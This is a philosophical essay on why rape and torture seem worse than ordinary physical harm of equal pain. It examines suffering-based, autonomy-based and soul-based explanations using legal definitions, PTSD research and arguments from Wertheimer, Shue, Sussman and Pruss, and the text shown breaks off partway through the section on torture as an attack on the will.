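# Why Rape and Torture Are Worse than Ordinary Physical Harm: Autonomy and the Soul as Explanations

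## What is being compared and what an explanation must do

Most people judge rape and torture to be worse than other injuries that hurt as much. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have explained the difference in several ways. The simplest explanation is that rape and torture cause more suffering, once one counts the fear at the time and the suffering in the years that follow. Another is that the rapist or torturer attacks the victim's power to direct their own life. Many people would say instead that such acts harm the soul, whereas a broken arm damages only the body. Some philosophers reject this division between soul and body and hold that a person is a living body, so misusing the body in certain ways is misusing the person.

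These explanations partly overlap, but they rest on different ideas of what a person is. This raises the question of whether the gravity of rape and torture makes sense only if people have souls, or whether it is enough that people can act for reasons. This report compares kinds of act. It does not rank survivors or imply anything about how much any of them suffered or should have suffered.

### The same pain from different hands

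Four people suffer bad burns on the hand, all equally painful. A cook touches a hot pan. A doctor who has run out of anaesthetic burns a patient to seal a wound. A man in a brawl shoves his opponent's hand against a stove. An interrogator ties a prisoner to a chair and burns his hand. Nobody has wronged the cook, and the patient probably owes the doctor thanks. The man burned in the brawl has a complaint against his opponent, perhaps a serious one, but what the interrogator did seems to be a different kind of wrong.

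The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* describes several cases in which someone causes extreme pain without committing torture, so torture must involve more than extreme pain. A person who sears someone by accident, or with their consent, has not tortured them. A climber who amputates a companion's trapped arm on a remote mountain is trying to save a life. A woman who bites the man raping her until he stops is defending herself, even though he is momentarily defenceless against the pain.

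Equal injuries can cause different amounts of pain, though. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, gave volunteers electric shocks adjusted to feel "very uncomfortable" to each of them, and told them that a partner in the next room was choosing their tasks. In one condition the partner chose the shock. In the other the partner chose a harmless listening task, but the volunteers knew they would get the shock instead, without the partner's knowledge. On a seven-point scale of discomfort, volunteers rated the shocks they thought intended at 3.62 on average, and the unintended ones at 3.00. They also got used to the unintended shocks as the session went on, but not to the intended ones. This is a modest effect in a study of 43 people, and it could hardly explain why torture is so much worse than a scuffle. But it does mean that the comparison has to hold fixed the pain the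 victim feels, rather than the voltage or the size of the burn.

Intention matters a good deal in itself. Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, showed 110 volunteers, mostly students, short animated scenes and asked how harshly they would punish the person who did the damage, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.5 for deliberate harm to a person, 37.1 for deliberate damage to an object and 21.4 for accidental harm to a person. The volunteers were therefore readier to punish someone for breaking a thing on purpose than for hurting a person by mistake. This helps a lot to explain why the cook's burn and the prisoner's burn look so different. It doesn't explain why the prisoner's case differs from the brawler's, because the brawler's opponent also meant to hurt him. The hard comparison is between a torturer and someone who isn't a torturer, when both intend pain and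 cause the same amount of it.

The puzzle goes further with rape, because the victim may feel no pain at all. Morgan's (2019) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *The Distinct Wrong of Sexual Attacks*, sets out pairs of assaults that differ only in that one is sexual. In one pair, both victims are unconscious, feel nothing, suffer no physical harm and never find out. In another, one assailant gropes a man through his clothes and the other punches him in the same place. The punch hurts more, but Morgan still treats the groping as the graver wrong. Some readers will be less sure about this pair than about the unconscious victims, where neither feels pain and the sexual contact still seems plainly worse.

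The philosopher David Benatar, whose challenge Morgan takes up, contrasts two attitudes to sex. One treats sex as morally like eating, subject only to the usual rules about force and deceit. The other reserves sex for committed love. Benatar argues that only people with the second attitude can explain why sexual assault is worse than other assault. Morgan rejects this conclusion but agrees that the challenge needs an answer. The judgement that rape is especially grave is widespread, but it still needs an explanation that people with quite different views about sex could accept.

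### Harm, autonomy and soul

Here, "ordinary physical harm" means bodily pain or injury, such as a broken arm from a fall or a punch, that does not work by taking over the victim's will or person.

A harm makes someone's life go worse, while a wrong is a breach of what others owe them. A hiker who slips and breaks an ankle suffers a harm, but nobody has wronged her. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary wrongs her, even if her life goes on exactly as before. Most serious crimes both harm and wrong their victims, so the two are easy to confuse. Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. A vandal who kicks a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car, because the car has no moral status.

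"Autonomy" has three senses here. As a capacity, it is the ability to form aims, weigh reasons and act on them. A woman who can compare a job abroad with staying near her parents, and then choose, has this capacity. As exercise, it is actually directing one's conduct at a given time. A man in a deep sleep is not doing that, although his capacity is intact. As authority, it is the standing to decide what may happen to oneself. The sleeping man keeps that too, which is why his flatmate may not cut off his hair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture uses all three senses when it describes torture as curtailing the exercise of autonomy, aiming to overwhelm a capacity for rational control, and infringing a right. A theory that proves one of these charges does not thereby prove the others.

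Authority over the body has a prominent place in feminist writing on rape. In a 1977 discussion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Rape* calls classic, Marilyn Frye and Carolyn Shafer describe a "domain" within which a person has the rightful power of consent, with the body at its centre. In their view, deliberately invading someone's body denies that there is a person there at all.

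Rational agency is the ability to act for reasons that one can examine and revise. Smokers use this ability when they ask whether the pleasure is worth the risk, decide that it is not, and quit. A hungry dog that eats is acting on a desire, but as far as anyone can tell, it does not ask whether the desire is a good one.

The word "soul" is more problematic. In one sense, it means an immaterial thing that thinks and wills. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Disembodied Souls Are People, Too*, defines it as a non-physical component of the person that has mental properties and no physical ones. Someone who believes that her dead grandmother's mind still exists without a body believes in a soul of this kind. This view is called substance dualism. It goes further than property dualism, which holds that a person is a single thing with both mental and physical properties. Huemer defends the soul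 but acknowledges that most contemporary philosophers think reality is entirely physical, so anyone who relies on it to explain why rape or torture is worse has much more to defend.

In the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, by contrast, the soul is the form of a living body, which makes it a living human being, and not a second thing inside it. A corpse an hour after death has nearly the same matter and shape as the living person had, but on this view it has no soul because it is no longer alive. "Soul" can also be used figuratively for a person's moral core or sense of self. A clerk who complains that his job is destroying his soul is using the word this way, without making a claim about what he consists of. A survivor who speaks of an injury to the soul may mean any of the three, and a listener can't tell which from the words alone.

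### How the law marks the difference

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) gives the best-known legal definition of torture. It covers acts that intentionally inflict "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental", for such purposes as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a reason based on discrimination. A public official must be behind the act or at least acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful punishment. It also excludes accidents, because nobody intends the pain, and surgery, because its purpose is different. The requirement of an official's involvement matters in a treaty between states, but a private kidnapper can do the same thing to a captive, and it is hard to see a moral difference. Under Article 2, no war, emergency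 or superior's order can justify torture, and Article 4 requires states to punish it in a way that reflects its "grave nature". The preamble derives human rights from the "inherent dignity of the human person", which suggests that the prohibition rests on more than pain.

Parts of the definition are still disputed. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notes disagreement over whether the torturer must intend the severe pain or only the act that causes it, and over whether omissions count. It also notes that the Inter-American convention on torture, adopted a year later, has no severity threshold.

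English law divides ordinary assaults mainly by how much harm the victim suffers, from common assault, which includes the slightest violence, up to grievous bodily harm (Sentencing Council, *Assault offences explained*, 2018). Section 39 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* makes common assault and battery summary offences and sets the penalty for them, while section 134 creates the offence of torture. Rape is an offence under section 1 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, and other sexual touching falls under section 3 as sexual assault.

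| Offence | What the offender does | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Common assault or battery | Uses violence, however slight, or makes someone expect it | 6 months (more if the victim is an emergency worker) |
| Sexual assault | Intentionally touches someone sexually, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 10 years |
| Rape | Intentionally penetrates someone with the penis, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | Life |
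| Torture | Intentionally inflicts severe pain or suffering, as an official or with an official's backing | Life |

The definitions of rape and sexual assault do not mention pain or injury. Morgan observes that in Britain a non-sexual assault carries a comparable penalty only when it causes severe injury. The pattern is similar in Australia, where the maximum sentence is five to ten years for sexual assault, depending on the state, and six months to five years for common assault. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, whom Morgan cites, remarks that prosecutors could charge every rape as assault or battery, but that most jurisdictions treat rape as a separate crime and punish it more heavily.

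The law sets the same maximum penalty for torture and rape, although the legal definition of torture requires severe suffering and that of rape does not require any. The two crimes may be grave for different reasons, so we should not assume at the outset that a single explanation will fit both.

Statutes also don't prove anything about morality by themselves. A maximum sentence is not the typical sentence, and legislatures have treated rape as grave for terrible reasons. For much of recorded history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rape, the law treated it as a property crime against the victim's husband or father, who often received the compensation. Traces of that idea lasted into the 1990s in the United States, where some husbands still could not be legally guilty of raping their wives.

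### What the comparison does not claim

The claim is that, other things being equal, an act is worse for being rape or torture. This does not imply that every rape or act of torture is worse than every other injury. A beating that leaves someone permanently disabled may well be worse than a brief episode of torture from which the victim recovers. The claim also does not imply that either is worse than killing, and philosophers disagree about whether torture is.

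Morgan adopts the philosopher David Archard's distinction between the core and aggravating harms of rape. Core harms are those that every rape inflicts. Aggravating harms, such as physical injury, emotional suffering, pregnancy or disease, make many rapes worse but are absent from some. An explanation of why rape is grave as a kind of act must therefore identify a core harm, even though aggravating harms can be the larger part of what a particular survivor has to live with.

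### Four tests

Any explanation of the difference should be able to do the following.

1. It should say what is bad beyond the pain. If the prisoner's burn and the brawler's burn hurt equally, the explanation has to find some other feature that the prisoner's case has and the brawler's lacks, and it has to show why that feature matters.

2. It should separate grave violations from slight ones. Every assault is at the least an unjustified touching without consent, and that description fits a shove on a crowded train. A pickpocket ignores his victim's wishes too. "The victim did not agree" is true of rape and true of these, so an account built on autonomy owes some further reason why control over one matter weighs so much more than control over another.

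3. It should cover victims who are unconscious or who lack mature agency. Cressida Heyes, whose work appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rape, argues that a person assaulted while unconscious can lose the ability to sleep in safety, which is a devastating harm, but it depends on finding out. The victim in Morgan's example never does. Young children raise a different difficulty, since they cannot yet make the kind of decision that an adult rapist overrides. Section 5 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes the rape of a child under 13 punishable by life imprisonment and does not mention consent at all.

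4. It should not imply that the victim is worth less afterwards. The old property view did exactly this, and it survives wherever people speak of raped women as "damaged goods". An explanation may say that the victim's life has gone worse, even that it has gone very badly wrong. Some people who have endured prolonged torture in prison can no longer manage work or family life once they are free. They have lost a great deal, and others owe them no less respect than before.

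An explanation that fails one of these tests may still be part of the truth. Suffering, for instance, plainly makes many rapes and tortures worse, whatever else does. The tests can also conflict. One way to meet the demand for something beyond pain is to name a precious thing that the act destroys, such as agency or an unspoiled soul. But if that thing is also what gives people their worth, destroying it would leave the victim worth less, and the explanation would not cover a child or a patient with dementia who never had it or has already lost it.

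## The view that greater suffering makes the difference

The prisoner and the man in the brawl had the same burn but very different experiences. The brawler was badly shaken but could hit back. The prisoner could not move his hand, did not know how long the interrogator would go on, and may still wake at night years later. If suffering is what makes torture worse, then the prisoner's fear, humiliation and bad nights fully explain why his case is worse than the brawler's.

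This view is attractive because it assumes little. Everyone already agrees that suffering is bad, whatever they think about souls or the will. The view also does well on most of the four tests. Fear and humiliation are harms beyond pain. A shove on a crowded train is trivial on this view because hardly anyone suffers from it. Small children and people with dementia can suffer as much as anyone, so the view covers them whether or not they can make decisions. It also doesn't imply that victims are worth less, since nobody thinks suffering lowers a person's worth. The view is weakest when the victim is unconscious.

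### Distress and the utilitarian sum

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defended this view of sexual assault in a 2003 book on consent. As Morgan explains, Wertheimer held that non-consensual sex wrongs people because it harms them, and that it is a special harm largely because people experience it as one. During the attack and for some time after, victims typically feel what he called distress, meaning emotional pain and other deeply unpleasant states of mind. In the longer term, they report worse psychological problems than victims of most other violent crimes. Susan Brison, a philosopher who survived a rape and attempted murder, wrote that she felt as though she had outlived herself.

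The argument does not depend on why rape hurts people in this way. If a cyclist knocks down a man with brittle bones and breaks his leg, it is no defence that a sturdier man would have been unhurt. Likewise, if most people find sexual assault devastating, an attacker who knows this does something much worse than throw a punch.

Wertheimer also argued that raping someone who never finds out is wrong because the act is likely to cause harm, even if this time it does not. Drunk drivers who get home safely have done wrong for the same reason. But this explanation works only where there is a real risk of harm, and Morgan points out that there may be almost none if the victim is in a long coma. Nor is it enough that the act would have caused terrible suffering if the victim had been awake, because the same is true of most surgery, and that does not count against the surgeon. Wertheimer seems to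 have accepted that where the usual harms are missing, non-consensual sex is "much less wrong or not wrong at all", a conclusion few people will share.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, treat torture in much the same way. They count the victim's pain and terror, the lasting damage, the fear among people who might be tortured next, and the harm to the torturers and the police forces that employ them. They weigh these harms against whatever good the torture does. They give torture no special status, but the harm it does is nearly always very large. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, reasoned like this in manuscripts from the 1770s and concluded that torture could be justified in rare emergencies.

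That conclusion troubles many people. In a blog post on torture, the philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines an unstoppable robot that will kill two people unless it sees someone torture an innocent person. He thinks a utilitarian might well approve of the torture and that most people would reject it. Utilitarians can reply that real interrogators are often wrong about what their prisoners know, and that governments that allow torture in emergencies tend to treat many situations as emergencies. A flat ban, like the one in the UN Convention, may therefore prevent more suffering than a rule with exceptions would. This is a good argument for the ban, but it doesn't show that the utilitarian is right about the robot.

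### Treating rape as one assault among others

If only suffering sets rape apart, someone who doubts that the suffering is special, or thinks it rests on a mistake, can doubt that rape is special. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1984 that rape is a kind of battery and that the law should punish it accordingly. He traced the belief that rape is worse than battery to the value people once placed on a woman's chastity. He thought that this explanation is "at best a dead justification" now that progressives and feminists have given up that idea.

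Harriet Baber (1987), in *How Bad Is Rape?*, goes further. She accepts that rape is a serious harm but holds that it is no more serious than other violent crimes. In her view, people regard it as the supreme evil because they see women mainly as lovers, wives and mothers, and so assume that sex is at the centre of a woman's life. She argues that having to do "pink-collar" work, the dull clerical and service jobs that fall mostly to women, harms women more seriously than rape does. Claudia Card's *Rape as a terrorist institution* quotes her argument that such work damages a woman's "welfare interests" and rape typically does not. Joel Feinberg's term covers basic things, such as health and a degree of freedom, that people need whatever else they want. Baber concludes that feminist organisations should put most of their resources into ending the segregation of women into these jobs.

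Baber may be right about harm, since forty years is a lot to lose to tedium. But suppose an employer offers a typist a dull job, treats her politely and pays her on time. Even if the job eventually does her more damage than an assault would have, the employer has done nothing comparable to rape. So anyone who accepts Baber's ranking of the harms has a reason to doubt that we can judge how bad a wrong is by the size of the harm.

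Michel Foucault took a similar position for a different reason. He wanted the law to stop regulating sexuality. In a 1977 round-table discussion, he suggested that the law should punish rape as physical violence and nothing more, so that in principle it would be no different from a punch in the face. He added that he was not sure women would agree.

Many did not. The feminist philosopher Ann Cahill replied that few women would think the two equivalent. She also used Foucault's own argument that power shapes people's bodies and habits against him, pointing out that the threat of rape affects how women move and where they feel able to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises further problems for the related slogan that rape is "violence, not sex". Many survivors have difficulties in their sexual relationships for months or years. Many rapes also involve no obvious violence apart from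 the rape itself, so a law that covered only violence could easily exclude them.

A defender of the suffering view can agree with nearly all of this. Damage to someone's sexual life is suffering, and a punch in the face doesn't usually cause it. The feminist reply refutes Foucault's assumption that rape and a punch do the same sort of damage, and researchers can investigate whether they do.

### How often lasting trauma follows

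Most of the research measures post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge long after the danger has passed. Researchers often ask people only about the worst thing that has happened to them, which exaggerates the risk of PTSD because the worst events are not typical. Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues (2017), in *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, avoided this problem by also asking about one event picked at random from each person's history and weighting the answers to represent all the traumas people reported. The surveys covered 68,894 people in 24 countries.

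| Event | Share followed by PTSD | Average duration of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 19.0% | 110 months |
| Physical abuse by a romantic partner | 11.7% | 83 months |
| Kidnapping | 11.0% | 116 months |
| Sexual assault other than rape | 10.5% | 114 months |
| Stalking | 7.6% | 127 months |
| Unexpected death of a loved one | 5.4% | 38 months |
| Life-threatening car accident | 2.6% | 53 months |
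| Physical assault | 2.5% | 23 months |

Rape led to PTSD more than seven times as often as physical assault did, and the symptoms lasted nearly five times as long. On this evidence, Foucault was badly wrong to compare rape with a punch. The figure for the duration of symptoms after stalking is very uncertain.

Some of the gap may come from the sex of the victims. Kessler and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to develop PTSD after the same kind of event. Women are also much more often the victims of sexual violence, while men are more often the victims of other assaults. *Prevalence of Life Stressors and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Among Women in Iceland* (2024), which surveyed only women, found probable PTSD in 36.9% of those reporting on a sexual assault and 26.2% of those reporting on a physical assault. This gap is still clear, but much smaller. But the two surveys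 are not strictly comparable. In Iceland 7,563 women had lived through a natural disaster, but the PTSD figure for disasters covers only 456 of them, presumably those who named it as their worst experience. If the assault figures were calculated the same way, they leave out milder assaults.

Memory is another problem. People in these surveys were often describing things that had happened decades earlier, and someone who is still ill has more reason to remember them. Also, 4.9% of Kessler's respondents said they had been through something they did not want to talk about.

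Studies that follow people from soon after the event depend less on memory. In *Serum adiponectin-levels are predictive of probable posttraumatic stress disorder in women*, researchers followed 542 women who had survived rape and 593 who had not been raped. Probable PTSD affected 45.6% of the first group and 13.4% of the second after three months, and 32.7% and 14.0% after six. The second group's PTSD most often followed armed robbery, a violent death in the family or torture. But not all the women in that group had been through a recent trauma when the study began, so the comparison shows that rape does lasting damage, but not that it does more damage than a beating.

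The psychologist Emily Dworkin and colleagues also found high rates of PTSD when they combined 22 studies of 2,106 survivors of sexual assault. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), 74.6% had PTSD in the first month and 41.5% a year after the assault. UW Medicine reports that most of the recovery took place in the first three months. These rates are far higher than Kessler's 19%. One likely reason is that follow-up studies often find their participants through clinics, which see the people who are struggling most. Another is that the interview in Kessler's surveys picked up only 38% of the cases that clinicians identified. Dworkin told the University of Illinois that, in her earlier meta-analysis, survivors of sexual assault had worse mental health than survivors of other traumas.

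Not every study finds a difference. In *Trauma and posttraumatic stress disorder in South Africa*, the risk of PTSD did not vary significantly between kinds of event, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out even large differences. The evidence is also less clear in war zones, where nearly everyone has lived through the conflict and the comparison group is therefore traumatised too. *A scoping review of the associations between mental health and factors related to HIV acquisition and disease progression in conflict-affected populations* includes a study from Kosovo in which 21.6% of women who reported rape had symptoms of PTSD, compared with 16.9% of other women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 2026 review, *Interpersonal Victimization and Post-Traumatic Stress Among Transgender and Gender Expansive People*, found mostly positive links between sexual assault and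 PTSD, but in one study survivors of assault reported fewer symptoms after the researchers adjusted for drinking.

### Pain, helplessness and torture

Torture allows a more direct test of whether pain causes the damage, because some torturers rely on it much more than others. The question mattered in practice in the 2000s. After reports of abuses by American forces in Guantánamo Bay, Iraq and Afghanistan, critics objected to a US Justice Department memorandum that defined torture narrowly. Under that definition, hooding, isolation and forced standing were not torture, because they do not cause severe physical pain.

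In *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment*, Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić (2007) studied 279 survivors of torture from Sarajevo, Banja Luka, Rijeka and Belgrade. Most were men, and the torture had taken place about eight years earlier on average. Psychiatrists and psychologists asked which of 46 kinds of ill-treatment they had experienced. The survivors rated each of these from 0 to 4 for distress and for loss of control, where 0 meant complete control and 4 meant complete helplessness. Having some control could mean protecting oneself in some way, or just managing to think about something else.

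Physical torture scored 3.4 for distress on average, psychological manipulation, such as threats and sham executions, scored 3.3, and humiliating treatment scored 3.0. So the survivors found some treatment that caused no physical pain about as distressing as treatment that caused a great deal. Sexual torture scored highest for both distress, at 3.5, and loss of control, at 3.0, compared with 2.4 for loss of control under physical torture.

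Of the 20 survivors who had suffered no physical torture, 45% still had PTSD, compared with 43% of the 44 who had been beaten and 60% of the 166 who had suffered other physical torture as well. These differences were not statistically significant. Loss of control predicted PTSD better. Each extra point on the overall scale raised the odds of PTSD by 70%, after allowing for age, sex, education, distress and the severity of the torture. Moving up one of the three groups raised the odds by 41%, but the margin of error ran from an 11% fall to a 125% rise.

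The result about control is stronger than the result about pain. With only 20 people in the first group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of physical torture, and a 41% increase would matter if it were real. But the people who had suffered the most physical torture had also suffered more of everything else, about 23 kinds of ill-treatment compared with 12 in the first group, and one would expect that to widen the gap. Memory could distort the finding about control, since someone who still has nightmares may remember being more helpless than he felt at the time. Başoğlu and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the ratings drew on detailed accounts of what people had done to cope.

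Other studies suggest that severe damage doesn't require much physical pain. In *After torture, everything changed* (2025), an interview study of torture survivors living in Norway, every participant described psychological torture as harder to endure than physical torture, with worse long-term effects. *The psychological subtype of intimate partner violence*, a meta-analysis of abuse between partners, found a strong association between psychological abuse and PTSD in women. In Kessler's surveys, stalking, which may involve no physical contact, led to PTSD three times as often as physical assault did.

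Injury still seems to make the psychological harm worse. Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Sexual assault victimization and psychopathology*, found larger effects on mental health in samples where more of the assaults involved strangers, weapons or physical injury. In *Identifying Risk Factors for PTSD in Women Seeking Medical Help after Rape*, 39% of the women developed PTSD within six months, and injury was one of the main risk factors. The legal scholar Michelle Anderson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maintains that rape by an acquaintance without further violence is at least as traumatic as violent rape. Dworkin's results make that doubtful as a general rule, though it may well be true for many survivors.

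Overall, pain is a poor predictor of lasting damage, and helplessness seems to be a better one. This counts against the view that only physical pain matters, but it fits Wertheimer's broader view quite well. It also fits the view that the attack on the victim's control over their own life is what matters, and that the suffering is a symptom of this attack. The studies cannot show which of these last two views is right, because both imply that helpless people will suffer most.

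### Damage and wrong

The studies measure harm, which can be large even when the wrong is small or absent. In Kessler's surveys, the unexpected death of a loved one led to PTSD about twice as often as a physical assault did. If the loved one died of a heart attack, nobody was wronged. In the South African study, the highest estimate for PTSD, 32.9%, was among people who had deliberately injured, tortured or killed someone. That estimate is shaky, but even if it is right, it doesn't show that these people were wronged by what they did.

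Başoğlu and colleagues describe an earlier study of political activists who had been tortured an average of 291 times, 67% of whom never developed PTSD. Many had prepared themselves mentally for what might happen. Their torturers did not wrong them any less because they coped well. For the same reason, Başoğlu and colleagues reject the American memorandum's requirement that mental suffering must cause "prolonged mental harm" to count as torture.

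Other people's reactions make it even harder to judge how wrong an act was from the damage that followed. The meta-analysis *Sexual Violence and Shame* confirms that shame is common after sexual violence, and friends, relatives and police officers often make it worse by disbelieving or blaming the survivor. Suppose two women go through similar rapes. One has a family who believe her and look after her, and she recovers within a year. The other has a family who throw her out, and she is ill for a decade. The second woman has suffered much more, but her family caused a good part of the difference, and the kindness of the first woman's family doesn't make what her rapist did any less wrong.

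The critic Camille Paglia has used the role of attitudes to dismiss the suffering, saying that a woman who finds rape totally devastating does not have a proper attitude to sex. Wertheimer can answer that the suffering is real whatever her attitude, but he cannot easily claim that it is a fitting response to what happened. Gardner and Shute, in *The Wrongness of Rape*, think any adequate account must support that claim.

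A defender of the suffering view can deal with some of these cases by considering the suffering the wrongdoer intended or could expect, rather than the suffering that resulted. The activists' torturers were trying to cause terrible suffering, the rapist had no idea what sort of family his victim had, and a heart attack is nobody's act. This is a clear improvement, because it makes the wrong consist in deliberately or recklessly exposing someone to great suffering. But it still implies that a wrong is worse when more suffering is expected.

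### Fifteen minutes of torture or twenty years in prison

Pruss has a puzzle that challenges this point. Suppose torture is wrong because of the harm it does to the victim. Suppose also that if an act is wrong for this reason, doing the same person a greater harm in the same circumstances is wrong too. Finally, suppose that if a well-informed, rational person thinking only of her own interests would choose one harm over another, the harm she avoids is the greater one.

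Nobody would call a man serving a twenty-year prison sentence irrational for enduring fifteen minutes of severe pain in order to escape. The sentence therefore seems to harm him more than brief torture would. So if it is wrong to torture him for fifteen minutes, it must be even more clearly wrong to lock him up for twenty years. Yet most people, including Pruss, think long sentences for serious crimes can be justified.

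Pruss originally made the same argument about income tax. The average American paid $9,377 in income tax in 2004. Investing that amount every year for forty years at 8% would yield about $2.4 million, and many sensible people would run through painful but harmless flames for that much money. He later dropped this version because he came to think that contributing to the community is good for the taxpayer, which is harder to say of spending twenty years in a cell.

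One of Pruss's readers objected that a greater harm is sometimes permissible because of the good that comes with it. Knocking someone out of the path of a car may hurt them more than a punch would, but it is still right. Preventing crimes may justify prison in the same way. But then it is hard to see why the state should not offer a prisoner fifteen minutes of torture instead, if that deterred other criminals equally well. He would prefer it, and it would cost much less. Pruss thinks this would be wrong even if the prisoner deserved the punishment and preferred it, and most people would surely agree. A utilitarian can reply that a state with official torturers would soon use them for worse things. That is probably true, but it bases the objection mainly on torture's effects on other people, when the prisoner being tortured seems to have the strongest complaint.

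Another reply is that torture is wrong because the torturer intends the harm, but judges also intend to imprison people. A different reader suggested that the torturer's purpose must be evil, but an interrogator who sincerely wants to prevent a bombing is still torturing his prisoner.

The comparison between the two harms is more open to question. The man who escapes through the flames has chosen his pain and can turn back. Başoğlu's results suggest that the same fifteen minutes of pain would do him much more damage if inflicted by an interrogator. So his willingness to run through fire doesn't show that he would prefer torture to prison. But some prisoners surely would prefer brief torture, even knowing the risks, to losing most of their adult lives. Solving the puzzle this way requires believing that even the briefest torture harms everyone more than the longest sentence a court may justly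 impose.

Someone who thinks suffering is what matters could also say that Pruss has changed the subject from suffering to harm. Twenty years in prison might take away more of what makes life good without causing anguish as intense as torture does. This seems to me the best reply, but it has to explain the difference by the intensity of suffering alone.

The view also fails to match ordinary judgements about wrongs. A woman who leaves her husband may knowingly cause him more intense and longer-lasting anguish than a man who breaks his jaw, but she need not have wronged him.

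Pruss's own solution is that torture is wrong because it is unloving, not because of the harm it does. Love seeks union with other people, and torture by its nature works against that union, even if the torturer means well. He says the same about lying and contraception within marriage, though he does not think they are as wrong as torture. Readers who see nothing wrong with contraception will want a different account of what torture does to the relationship between two people. Pruss also mentions that a follower of Immanuel Kant could deny that torture is wrong because of the harm. For a Kantian, it would be wrong because of how the torturer treats a being who can reason and choose, and the prisoner could have that complaint even if he would have preferred the fifteen minutes to the twenty years.

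## Torture as an attack on the victim's will

In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue compared torture with war to find out what, besides the amount of harm, makes torture wrong. *Shue on Torture*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, breaks his puzzle into three statements: killing is permissible in a justified war, torture does its victim less harm than killing does, and torture is impermissible even in a justified war. The puzzle is why a soldier may do the greater harm but not the lesser one.

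Shue replied that torture is always an assault on the defenceless, which killing in combat need not be. A soldier who comes under fire can shoot back, but torture begins when the fight is over and the victim can do nothing to protect himself. Shue thought the rules of war protect civilians for much the same reason, to keep the fight at least roughly fair, though he admitted that this is a romantic picture of war.

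The ideal of a fair fight may be too romantic to support the argument. Uwe Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture: The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz*, defends torture in rare emergencies. He points out that an army may shell enemy trenches from beyond the range of return fire. The men in the trenches are as defenceless as any prisoner, but the laws of war allow the attack as long as it is proportionate. Fairness doesn't explain why torturing prisoners is forbidden either, because if the rules let both armies do it, neither would have an unfair advantage.

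The class notes suggest that what matters is whether someone poses a threat. Soldiers in a trench pose one, while a man tied to a chair does not, although he may have a part in something that does. The distinction between eliminative and opportunistic harm in *Legitimating Torture?*, a reply to Steinhoff's later work, seems more useful here. Shelling a trench is eliminative, because the gunner wants the soldiers out of the way and would be just as pleased if they had stayed at home. Torture during an interrogation is opportunistic, because the interrogator needs the prisoner in order to get something from him.

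The victim's helplessness matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. A thug who punches a man in a wheelchair does something vile to a defenceless person, but he isn't torturing him. The interrogator wants his victim helpless so that he can do something further to him.

### Using a person's own pain against him

David Sussman (2005), in *What's Wrong with Torture?*, tries to describe this further thing. He begins with the inequality between torturer and victim. The torturer can do whatever he likes for as long as he likes, while the victim cannot fight, leave or hide, and depends on the torturer for everything, including an end to the pain. Sussman doesn't think this dependence is enough to explain what is special about torture. According to a summary by the political theorist Maureen Ramsay, he also doesn't think it is enough that the torturer uses someone for an end that person could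 not reasonably agree to. Neither feature is unique to torture, since kidnappers also use people and their hostages are also helpless.

A rope around a man's wrists is outside him, and he can hate it as he would an enemy. But his pain arises in his own body, and the wish for it to stop is his own. Yet he has no command over the pain, because he can't refuse to feel a burn the way he can refuse to listen to an argument.

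The torturer exploits the victim's wish for relief by making obedience the only way to get it. As the pain goes on, wanting it to stop becomes harder to tell from wanting to obey. In Sussman's words, the victim's body begins to "express the torturer's will".

As a result, the victim feels "simultaneously powerless and yet actively complicit in his own violation". If he talks, he says the words himself, and if he stays silent, he has to fight a part of himself that is on the torturer's side. Sussman calls this a forced self-betrayal. He claims that torture makes the victim feel as though he has colluded with the torturer, and that doing this to someone is a distinctive wrong. The victim hasn't actually colluded with anyone, and nobody should blame him for talking.

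This is also why Sussman thinks torture is closer to rape than to most of what soldiers and police officers do. A soldier who shoots an enemy only needs the enemy's body to fall, whereas a rapist, like a torturer, takes over something through which the victim feels and acts. Survivors of either may feel that their own body failed them, for instance by freezing, and may be ashamed of having "taken part" even though they did not.

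Jeff McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, complains that much writing against torture appeals to human dignity without explaining what dignity is, which he considers no use. Sussman's account answers this complaint, since it at least describes specifically what the torturer does to his victim. Others describe the loss differently. In *Torture and Dignity*, for example, Bernstein (2013) links lost dignity to lost trust in the world.

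### One burn in three situations

The burns hurt equally for the patient whose wound the doctor burned shut without anaesthetic, the man whose opponent shoved his hand against a stove, and the prisoner. Suppose the interrogator wants the name of the friend who hid the prisoner from the police.

For a minute, the pain leaves the patient hardly able to think, let alone direct his own conduct, and he wants only to pull his hand away. He knew he would want to, so he asked the doctor to hold his wrist and ignore any shouting. She is helping him carry out his own decision despite the pain, and would gladly have given him an anaesthetic. If she had gone ahead after he refused, she would have seriously wronged him by overriding his authority over his body, but she still would not have been using his pain to make him do anything.

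The brawler also wants to pull his hand away, and he should. The pain makes him do it faster. Even if he is losing the fight, what he feels still motivates him to do what he has reason to do. His opponent wants only to hurt him.

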